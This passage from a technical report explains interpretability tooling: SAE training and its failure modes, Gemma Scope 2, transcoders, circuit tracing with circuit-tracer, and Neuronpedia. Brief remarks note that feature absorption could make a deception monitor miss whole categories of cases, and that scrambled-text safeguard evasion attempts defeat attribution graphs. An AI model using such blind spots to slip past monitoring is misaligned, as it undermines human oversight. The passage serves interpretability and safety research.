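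SAELens next needs activations. The sample run has 30,000 steps with 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens. By default, the library downloads text as it goes, runs the language model on it and passes the activations to the SAE. It can also store all the activations on disk first, so the language model has to run only once even if the researcher trains ten SAEs with different settings. But at four bytes per number, the activations for this toy run would take up about 500 gigabytes.

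Before training, Lieberum and colleagues shuffle the activations in groups of about a million, so that a batch doesn't consist of neighbouring words. They also divide all activations from the same place in the model by a constant, so that their average squared length is 1. Without this step, the same λ would have very different effects on different layers, because raw activations can differ in length by several orders of magnitude between layers.

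The sample run raises the L1 penalty gradually over the first 1,500 steps and reduces the size of the weight updates over the last 6,000. According to the guide, training a decent SAE for a real language model typically takes hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor. SAELens also saves the training settings with the SAE, so other people can look up the settings for a published SAE and start from them.

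During training, the researcher monitors the reconstruction quality, the L0 and the number of dead features, which SAELens can log to a service called Weights & Biases. A common measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. If the SAE's error is 10 and the error from guessing the mean is 50, the fraction is 0.2.

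This fraction treats all parts of an activation alike, including parts the model hardly uses. Lieberum and colleagues also replace the activation with the SAE's approximation while the model runs and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Replacing residual stream activations worsens prediction more than replacing the output of attention or of the small networks, although the unexplained fractions are similar. The researchers suspect this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas one layer's attention contributes only a small part of it.

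Good values on all of these measures don't establish that the features are right. Google DeepMind notes in the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

### Dead features and a badly chosen L0

A dead feature never becomes active on any text. It tends to stay dead because a feature with a strength of zero contributes nothing to the output, so the training algorithm has no signal for changing it. In the training log, the count of dead features rises and doesn't come down. If half of an SAE's 16,384 features are dead, it effectively has 8,192 and reconstructs its input less accurately.

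The sample run increases the L1 penalty gradually because a strong penalty at the start can silence features before they have learned a useful direction. The starting weights also matter. Lieberum and colleagues begin with an encoder that mirrors the decoder, so each feature initially responds to its own direction. *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, a manual from OpenMOSS, the group that made Llama Scope, warns that dead features are especially common in SAEs for attention outputs, which vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions.

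Some features have the opposite fault and are active on a large share of all tokens, so it is hard to say what they represent. Goodfire writes in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* that it kept the older L1 design for its first public tool because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs seemed to have such features. The company had not investigated how much harm they do, and describes the choice as a cautious one that saved time.

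A badly chosen L0 is harder to notice. The log shows the L0, but in a real language model nobody knows what it should be. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) therefore used artificial data, made by adding up known directions, 11 of which were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered these directions exactly. One trained with an L0 of 18 mixed some of them together but still got many right. In one trained with an L0 of 5, every feature was wrong to some degree.

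Setting L0 even slightly too low can distort an SAE's features. In a simpler test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE trained at 1.8 mixed its features according to how often the underlying directions occurred together. A feature for one direction took on a positive part of another that often occurred with it, or a negative part of one that rarely did. Sparser SAEs give a researcher fewer features to read for each token, but this evidence suggests it is safer to set L0 too high than too low. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model, where the concepts may not be neat directions.

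Chanin and colleagues found a related pattern in real SAEs when they searched Gemma Scope for features that detect a word's first letter. In SAEs with a low L0, such features were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed few of the right words but were often active on wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The researchers warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the results also differed from letter to letter.

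### Feature absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature has taken over. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a mammal feature that does not activate on pigs because another feature covers them. Someone labeling the mammal feature sees a long list of mammals and has no reason to suspect that pigs are missing.

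The sparsity penalty causes this fault. For example, a model might represent the word "short" with two directions at right angles, one for words starting with S and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two active features, whose strengths add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the activation equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty then falls from 2 to 1.41 and the L0 from 2 to 1, provided that the feature for S-words stays inactive on "short". Training therefore favours an S-word feature that doesn't activate on "short".

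Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using SAELens on artificial data with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that the second direction occurred only with the first. The first was present in 25 per cent of cases and the second in 5 per cent. The feature for the first direction then activated only when the second was absent, so it missed a fifth of the cases where the first was present. The feature for the second direction pointed towards the sum of the two. The other two features were unaffected.

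They found the same thing in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B (the fourth layer, counting from 0). Feature 6510 seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But it doesn't activate on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, activates instead.

Feature 1085 is only about a fifth as aligned with the direction for S-words as feature 6510 is. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers switched off only the part of feature 1085 that remained after removing the S direction, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the letter information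 that feature 1085 had absorbed.

To find such gaps, researchers compare a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes collecting the words that the probe classifies correctly but the main features miss, then looking for another active feature that points in the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption only if the main features are nearly zero and one other feature supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe's direction.

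The test needs labelled examples, so it works only for concepts the researcher already has in mind. Labels are easy to get for first letters but much harder to get for deception, where an unreliable feature would also do the most harm, since a monitor built on it could miss a whole category of cases. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concluded that adjusting the width or the L0 is not enough to remove it.

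Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective to make absorption less attractive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the design, nests several dictionaries of increasing size in one SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction from the first m features, up to notation, as

x̂(m) = W_dec[first m columns] · f[first m strengths] + b

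Training adds up the reconstruction errors for several values of m. An example in the SAELens guide uses 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, so the first 4,096 features must give a usable reconstruction by themselves. Suppose the feature for S-words is in this first group and the one for "short" comes later. If the S-word feature doesn't activate on "short", no other feature in its group can compensate, and the error of the smallest dictionary rises. Common, general features therefore tend to come first and specific ones later. Google DeepMind found that earlier features in its own Matryoshka SAEs were active considerably more often.

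Each training step takes longer with a Matryoshka SAE because it reconstructs every activation several times. The SAELens guide also lists feature hedging as a risk, in which a dictionary that is too small blends related concepts into one feature. The innermost dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE is small on purpose, so it could have this problem. Nesting does not make the features stable either. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a second training run, or a run with a different L0, may not find the same useful features.

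### Gemma Scope in 2024

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope on 31 July. At the time, most published SAEs for modern models covered a single layer, and several of the best covered models that outsiders could not download. Gemma Scope had more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different L0s, and over 30 million features in total. All the SAEs used JumpReLU. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of them on activations from the base versions of Gemma 2, which had not been trained as chat assistants.

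The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power needed to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (23 million gigabytes) of activations. They kept the activations because, by their estimate, storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as running the language models again to regenerate them once.

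Other researchers later documented faults in this set, including absorption. The set was also of little use for studying chat models, since it included SAEs trained on only three layers of one chat model.

### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Google DeepMind released the second version of Gemma Scope on 19 December 2025. It covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the feed-forward network. The release also includes transcoders, which are used mainly to trace how features in different layers affect one another.

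| Type | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, three sites | Every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| SAEs, three sites | Four chosen layers | 16k, 65k, 262k, and 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | Every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | Four chosen layers | 16k, 65k, 262k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | Four chosen layers together | 65k, 262k, 524k, 1M | 50, 150 |
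| Cross-layer transcoders, 270M and 1B models only | All layers together | 262k, 524k | 50, 150 |

The four chosen layers are about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. For one combination of width and L0 in each of these smaller groups, the team also published SAEs trained from different random starting points, so users can check how much the features depend on the starting point.

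Files and web pages usually describe the L0 in words. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* defines "small" as 10 to 20 active features, "medium" as 30 to 60 and "big" as 90 to 150, but in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the ten models, "big" starts at 60. Each SAE comes with a configuration file that gives the exact figure. The sample code on that page requests layer 12 from the folder for the chosen layers, but the chosen layers in this model are 9, 17, 22 and 29, so users should also check the layer.

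A crosscoder is an SAE that reads activations from several layers at once. Crosscoders are meant to address a problem with single-layer SAEs, which can split one concept among several layers and show only part of it in each. In the Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it can't use information the model hasn't yet computed. The number of parameters in this design grows with the square of the number of layers. The team shortened training by starting from the features of finished single-layer SAEs.

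The training differed from the first version in several ways. All the SAEs use JumpReLU with a form of the Matryoshka objective. In place of a penalty that simply grows with the number of active features, the team set a target T and penalised departures from it:

penalty = λ · (2/T) · (L0 − T)²

With a target L0 of 50, the penalty is 4λ at an L0 of 40 or 60 and 100λ at an L0 of 100. Making the SAE sparser than intended therefore doesn't reduce the penalty. The researcher also no longer has to guess which λ leads to which L0.

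A second penalty applies to features that are active too often. A strong version eliminated every feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, which deals with the problem that had worried Goodfire. Google DeepMind's tests give some support for penalising these features. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from example passages, then tried to identify which other passages activated it using only that explanation. Features that were active less often scored somewhat better.

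The team made the SAEs for chat models by copying those for the base models and training them further on conversations, with questions from two public collections and answers generated by Gemma. They also gave a few SAEs a short final round of training, with a loss that also penalized changes the SAE's approximation caused in the language model's predictions.

Google DeepMind says that the Matryoshka technique resolves certain flaws discovered in the first version of Gemma Scope, but its technical paper offers weaker support for this. The paper shows that general features come first, as intended, but reports no measurement of absorption and lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

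### Why most groups download SAEs

The size of a single SAE follows from the equations. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of a feature and a number in the activation. Taking the residual stream of the 27B model as 5,376 numbers wide, an SAE with 262,144 features has

2 × 5,376 × 262,144 = 2,818,572,288

weights. The biases and thresholds add about half a million more, for a total of 2.8 billion parameters. This makes the SAE for one layer larger than many complete language models. The SAELens' *Usage Guide* gives the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B as 2,304 numbers, so an SAE of width 16,384 for that model has only about 76 million parameters, or one thirty-seventh as many.

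At four bytes per number, the large SAE takes up 11 gigabytes. Training it takes about 45 gigabytes, because the usual algorithm stores three more numbers for each parameter. If a group trained it on 8 billion tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues did for most of their wider SAEs, the activations for this one layer would fill about 172 terabytes of disk.

An A100 running at half its peak speed would need about ten days to train the autoencoder, based on the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Before that, it would have to run the 27B model over the same text, which could take up to another month, depending on how deep in the model the layer is. Using several processors would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the cost.

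A researcher may need more than one SAE, because they can't always tell in advance which layer will matter. With 62 layers, three sites, two widths and two L0s, Gemma Scope 2 has 744 SAEs for the base version of the 27B model, not counting the larger selection at the four chosen layers. Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for the whole project, nearly five times as much as for the first version, and training more than a trillion parameters. Few university groups could train SAEs at this scale, but downloading them requires only bandwidth and disk space. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* is one of the studies that used released SAEs.

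Cost is a weaker reason to use a released set for people who need only one or two SAEs. A single researcher can easily train one for a small model, which the SAELens guide estimates takes a few hours. Gemma Scope 2 also doesn't cover the successors to Gemma 3. By June 2026, Neuronpedia's catalogue included SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, all credited to David Chanin, as well as larger sets from companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen Scope. Individuals can therefore fill gaps for new models quickly, but they usually don't cover every layer and site.

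### Choosing a released SAE and loading it

For finding features connected with some behaviour, or for steering, Google DeepMind's announcement recommends the residual-stream SAEs for the four chosen layers, with a width of 262k and a medium L0. On the download page, Google DeepMind also suggests a width of 65k. For tracing a calculation through the model, the team recommends the transcoders for all layers, in the version with an added direct connection from input to output. A width of 16k may be better for tracing, because the analysis takes a lot of compute in large models.

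The recommended medium L0 is close to the range in which Chanin and colleagues found the clearest first-letter features in Gemma 2, though they studied different SAEs and only one simple task. The sets that cover every layer have target L0s of 10 and 100, so medium SAEs are available for only four layers of each model.

SAELens can load an SAE from its own list of known releases, which includes both versions of Gemma Scope, from any Hugging Face repository with SAEs made by SAELens, or from the user's disk. Other training libraries save their SAEs in different formats, but a user can write a loader that translates the file, and the SAELens maintainers invite people to contribute such loaders to the library. Once loaded, all SAEs have the same commands. `encode` turns an activation into feature strengths, and `decode` turns feature strengths back into an activation.

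These commands need only an array of the right size, which any program can produce. The usage guide has examples for TransformerLens, nnsight and Hugging Face's library on its own. With TransformerLens, SAELens can insert the SAE into the running model, so researchers can attach hooks to single features and, for example, set one to zero. Gemma 3 works only with the new loading system in TransformerLens 3.0, and SAELens's support for that system was still in beta in April 2026.

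Inserting an SAE replaces the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, so the model's answers may change before the researcher edits any feature. SAELens can add back the error term x − x̂, which restores the original activation exactly. Setting a feature to zero then subtracts only that feature's direction times its strength from the activation, so any change in the answer comes from the intervention.

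Most mistakes at this stage come from giving an SAE the wrong activations. According to the guide, users of the older TransformerLens loader should switch off weight processing, since most SAEs are trained on activations from unprocessed models. Hook names also differ between libraries. The guide's nnsight example always takes item 0 of a layer's output, so it has the same problem as other older scripts with models affected by version 4.54 of the Transformers library. Checking the array's shape and the L0 on a few ordinary sentences takes a minute. An L0 far from the one in the configuration file suggests that the SAE and the activations don't match.

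## Tracing circuits with common code: circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

An SAE feature can show that a model represents Texas at some layer, but not what caused that representation or how later layers use it. A circuit is a set of features and connections that leads from a prompt to an output. Researchers can now trace circuits in open models with circuit-tracer, a shared library, and publish them on the website Neuronpedia. Both tools rely on transcoders.

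### From SAEs to transcoders

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, the small network that processes every token's vector separately. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but instead of reproducing its input x, it tries to produce the MLP's output y:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · S(f), where y = MLP(x)

A trained transcoder can therefore take the MLP's place in the model, whereas an SAE only describes the activation at one point.

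This makes connections between features much easier to calculate. With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, an early feature affects a later one through thousands of neurons, and the effect depends on what else is active. With transcoders, each feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and a later feature's encoder measures how far the stream points in the encoder's direction. The connection between the two features is the dot product of these directions. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives this as its main motivation, because part of the resulting circuit is the same for every input.

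Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. A cross-layer feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output there and at every later layer. The predicted output for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers k up to ℓ:

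ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

Here a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k. The team trained all layers together, with a sparsity penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger. Unlike the L1 penalty, it doesn't keep pushing strong features down.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter circuits than per-layer ones. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The average path length in that graph fell from 3.7 to 2.3. However, the original model may build up the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, in which case the shorter circuit would misdescribe it. Cross-layer transcoders also require more computing resources. A model with 17 MLPs needs 153 decoder matrices for a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 17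 for per-layer transcoders.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features on one prompt contribute to one another and to the next token. The first step in building one is to replace every MLP with transcoder features, which produces a poor copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model. With the largest, the copy had the same most likely token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. They had left out prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, where it was at least 80 per cent confident.

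For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back the error, the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token takes from earlier ones) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's output exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it is no evidence that the transcoders work the way the MLPs do.

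With these parts fixed, everything between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's strength times the weight of the connection:

E(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the encoder applies its threshold. In a made-up example, a "say Austin" feature gets 3.0 from Texas features, 1.5 from a feature for capitals, −0.5 from a feature for sports and 1.0 from errors, so its input is 5.0. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target, so the software doesn't need to switch off each source in turn.

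A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example, the Texas features get 3.0/6.0, or 0.5. If the "say Austin" feature in turn has a share of 0.4 in the input to the output "Austin", the path from Texas through it has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With A as the matrix of these shares and I as the identity matrix, the sum over paths of every length is

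B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen fraction of the total influence on the output, 0.8 by default. Ameisen and colleagues show how this pruning affects the graph for an invented acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
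|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

The replacement score, a stricter measure, counts only influence that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error. On one test prompt, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78 and 0.80, but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61.

The researcher does the remaining work by hand. She reads the passages that activate each feature, labels the feature, and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes". The finished graph is a hypothesis about the model, which she tests by changing features in the original model and observing the downstream effects.

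### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces how Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could use a stored link directly from Dallas to Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas, and its answer alone doesn't show which it did.

The researchers loaded the model with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model gave Austin a probability of 0.441 before any intervention, followed by "not" at 0.077 and "the" at 0.053. The text of the paper words this prompt differently. In the graph, the researchers found features for Texas at the Dallas token. The Texas group in the annotated version on Neuronpedia has six features, spread over layers 4 to 20. The researchers then repeated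 this with Oakland instead of Dallas and found features for California.

If the model uses the state to choose the capital, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento. The team multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably their value on the Oakland prompt. They did this in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the features to have an effect.

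| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | below 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | below 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The model switched to the capital of the right state, which random damage would be very unlikely to cause. But the factors are large, and multiplying by −4 makes a transcoder feature's strength negative, which never happens in normal use. The experiment is good evidence that the features can control which capital the model names, but weaker evidence about how much of Austin's original 0.441 depended on them. The Gemma graph also contains shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin that don't pass through Texas.

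Lin (2025) reports two more tests on the same model in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. When Lin suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered Texas. When he suppressed the Texas features, it answered Albany, the capital of New York, which fits the proposed circuit's prediction that the model would still name a state capital, but the wrong one. Lin calls these results strong evidence but not proof.

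### What a graph leaves out

Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Earlier methods for studying induction heads could find this. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer B to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the year listed under B, as the right one.

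Another gap comes from errors, which enter the graph as nodes with no inputs, so any path that reaches one stops there. For the Haiku model, the team's largest transcoder had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent, even though it used an average of 235 features per token. The error is worse on unusual text. When the researchers gave the model a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. This is a serious limitation for safety research, since attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

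Graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. An explanation of a made-up answer about an unknown person has to include whatever suppressed the "can't answer" features. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. An ordinary graph of one prompt wouldn't have included them.

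Pruning then removes many weak paths. Each may matter little, but together they can matter more than the paths that remain. At the default setting, the acronym graph accounts for only 70% of the important inputs. Published diagrams are even smaller because researchers leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

A complete graph also doesn't guarantee that the transcoder calculates its outputs the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by switching off features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in both the original and the adjusted model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably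 over further layers. A single edge between nearby layers is therefore more reliable than a long chain of edges.

### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic's original code worked on its own models, whose internals outsiders cannot access. On 29 May 2025, the company released an open version for public models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in its fellowship programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. In the announcement, Anthropic says that understanding of AI models lags far behind progress in their capabilities, and that it hopes the tools will let more people study them.

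The library combines steps that previously required several programs. A user loads a model and its transcoders, and the command `attribute(model, prompt)` returns the graph. By default, it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95 per cent of the probability. Other commands prune the graph, open it in a browser and run interventions. For example, a user passes `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)` to set feature 3829 in layer 8 to a strength of 5.0 at token position 3.

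circuit-tracer doesn't train transcoders, because other libraries already do this and training is the expensive part. It accepts transcoders from any source if they come with a file describing where they fit in the model. The first release used Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library leaves their decoders on disk and loads only what it needs. This brings Gemma 2 2B within reach of the free processors on Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser. When the paper appeared in November 2025, the library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, against 2 billion for earlier open-source tools.

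circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens by default and can use nnsight for models that TransformerLens doesn't support, though more slowly and with more memory. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 models require nnsight. The PyPI package comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, but its citation still points to Decode Research's repository. Someone trying to reproduce a graph should therefore record which of the two they installed.

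In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include the missing attention steps. The OpenMOSS group created this kind of graph by replacing the attention steps, as well as the MLPs, with sparse features. For each attention feature, the graph lists the pairs of features that contributed most to directing attention, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. In the Aunt Sally example, such a pair could link a feature at the current "Aunt" to a feature at "Sally" that indicates "Aunt" came before it. The announcement includes a new version of the Dallas graph but no measurements of how closely the attention features match the model. The circuit-tracer library received a smaller update at the same time, which added support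 for transcoders with a TopK activation function.

### Neuronpedia as a shared store

Neuronpedia gives every feature it hosts a page with a fixed address, made up of the model, the layer, the set of SAEs or transcoders and a number, so two groups can refer to exactly the same feature. The page shows passages in which the feature is active and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Graphs also have addresses, and a link to one records which nodes a researcher selected and how she grouped them, so readers can open her circuit and disagree with it. Users can also upload graphs made with other software, as Goodfire and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, have done. The site hosts Anthropic's published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but readers can't test those because they have no access to the model.

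A language model writes most of Neuronpedia's feature labels. The site's older method gave the model tokens and how strongly the feature activated on each. This often fails for features about the next word. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that the old method labelled "citation numbers". In all the passages that activated it most strongly, the token after the peak activation was an 8. The new method also gives the model the tokens that follow the peaks and the outputs that the feature promotes, and it produced the label "say 8". Lin acknowledges that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because it relies more on lists of tokens than on their context.

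Labels for the same feature can vary a lot. In the Dallas graph, the old method described feature 5943 in layer 21 as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new method labelled it "cities". Hanna and colleagues grouped it by hand under "capital cities / say a capital city". A reader who saw only the old label would probably have overlooked the feature, and the new label alone might not have led them to link it to capitals.

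Researchers usually score a label as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope 2, by measuring how well a language model can pick out the feature's active passages from the label alone. In some versions, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. The score depends on the passages chosen. If none of the inactive passages mentions a place, "cities" and "capital cities" will score equally well, though only one may be right. Choosing strongly active passages also makes a label look better than it is if the feature means something else when it is weakly active. Hanna and colleagues describe the best way to evaluate labels as an open question.

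Addition is a rare case where researchers can check feature labels exactly, because they can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found many mistakes in the labels they had given after reading example passages. For example, they had labeled a feature as marking any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusal, where no such complete test exists.

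Neuronpedia lets users steer models with the features they find. In August 2025, it added steering to the graph pages for Gemma 2 2B, so people can propose a circuit and test it without writing code. At that point, graphs for the newly added Qwen3-4B didn't support steering and were limited to 64 tokens, which is too short for most of the written reasoning that makes the model interesting.

Many papers link to Neuronpedia, so it would be a weak point if only one organisation could run it. Neuronpedia released its source code and 4 terabytes of data on 31 March 2025 so that others can set up a copy. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site has since expanded well beyond SAEs. In May 2026, it collaborated with Anthropic to add natural language autoencoders, which use ordinary text where an SAE uses a list of feature strengths. It added the Jacobian lens in July. A Jacobian is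 a table of derivatives that shows how much each output of a calculation changes with each input. Neuronpedia has also published a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

### The joint work of August 2025

Shared code made it easier for groups to compare versions of the method. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published *The Circuits Research Landscape* on Neuronpedia. Four teams split the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder.

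By then, there were three implementations besides Anthropic's own: circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's Attribute library, and internal code at Goodfire. The groups reproduced many of the original paper's findings in small open models, including the intermediate Texas step in Gemma 2 2B. They also reported new findings, such as features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where a clause ends. Changing these features alters how the model continues an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Several people who developed the original method took part, so this was not an outside check. But the groups used different models, transcoders and code, so the original results are unlikely to have come from a bug or a peculiarity of Claude.

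The results differed more when the groups compared graphs with circuits found by other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. A 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already described a circuit for this task. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoders produced readable features that help with the task, but many were much narrower than expected from that circuit. One was active only for years ending close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help find a larger number. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders are trained.

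Findings about addition conflict in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. The graphs instead contain many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues had described the two accounts as coarse and fine versions of the same procedure, but the joint report treats the loss of the helix as a fault. Transcoders are trained to produce correct outputs but not to preserve the geometry of the activations, so they can break a smooth curve into pieces. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to find a rule for x + y.

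To compare transcoders, the teams trained each type on 100 million tokens of GPT-2 activations, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally did best, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. The choice between ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU made less difference. To get a small graph, the teams recommend training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have and pruning the rest, rather than making the transcoder very sparse in training, which they found less effective.

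Some changes improved one measure but not another. The teams fine-tuned one transcoder so that replacing the MLPs with it changed the model's predictions less. This reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from input to output alongside the sparse features, had the same problem. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) had found them better than SAEs and ordinary transcoders, with higher scores for automatic labels and less damage to the model's predictions. In the joint tests on GPT-2, they reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately but mostly had lower replacement scores than versions without the connection. The teams suspect that the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had a slight advantage overall,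 and Google DeepMind later recommended them for tracing circuits in Gemma 3. The best design seems to depend on the model and on whether the researcher wants an accurate substitute for the MLP or a graph that traces back to the prompt.

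## Finding out who builds, pays for and uses the tools

Small, overlapping groups of people build the shared tools. The author list of *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, includes Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, and Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin, who have maintained SAELens. It also includes Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia, and Can Rager and Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the nnsight paper. The users are much harder to identify, because anyone can download the code without giving a name or a reason.

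### Builders and funders

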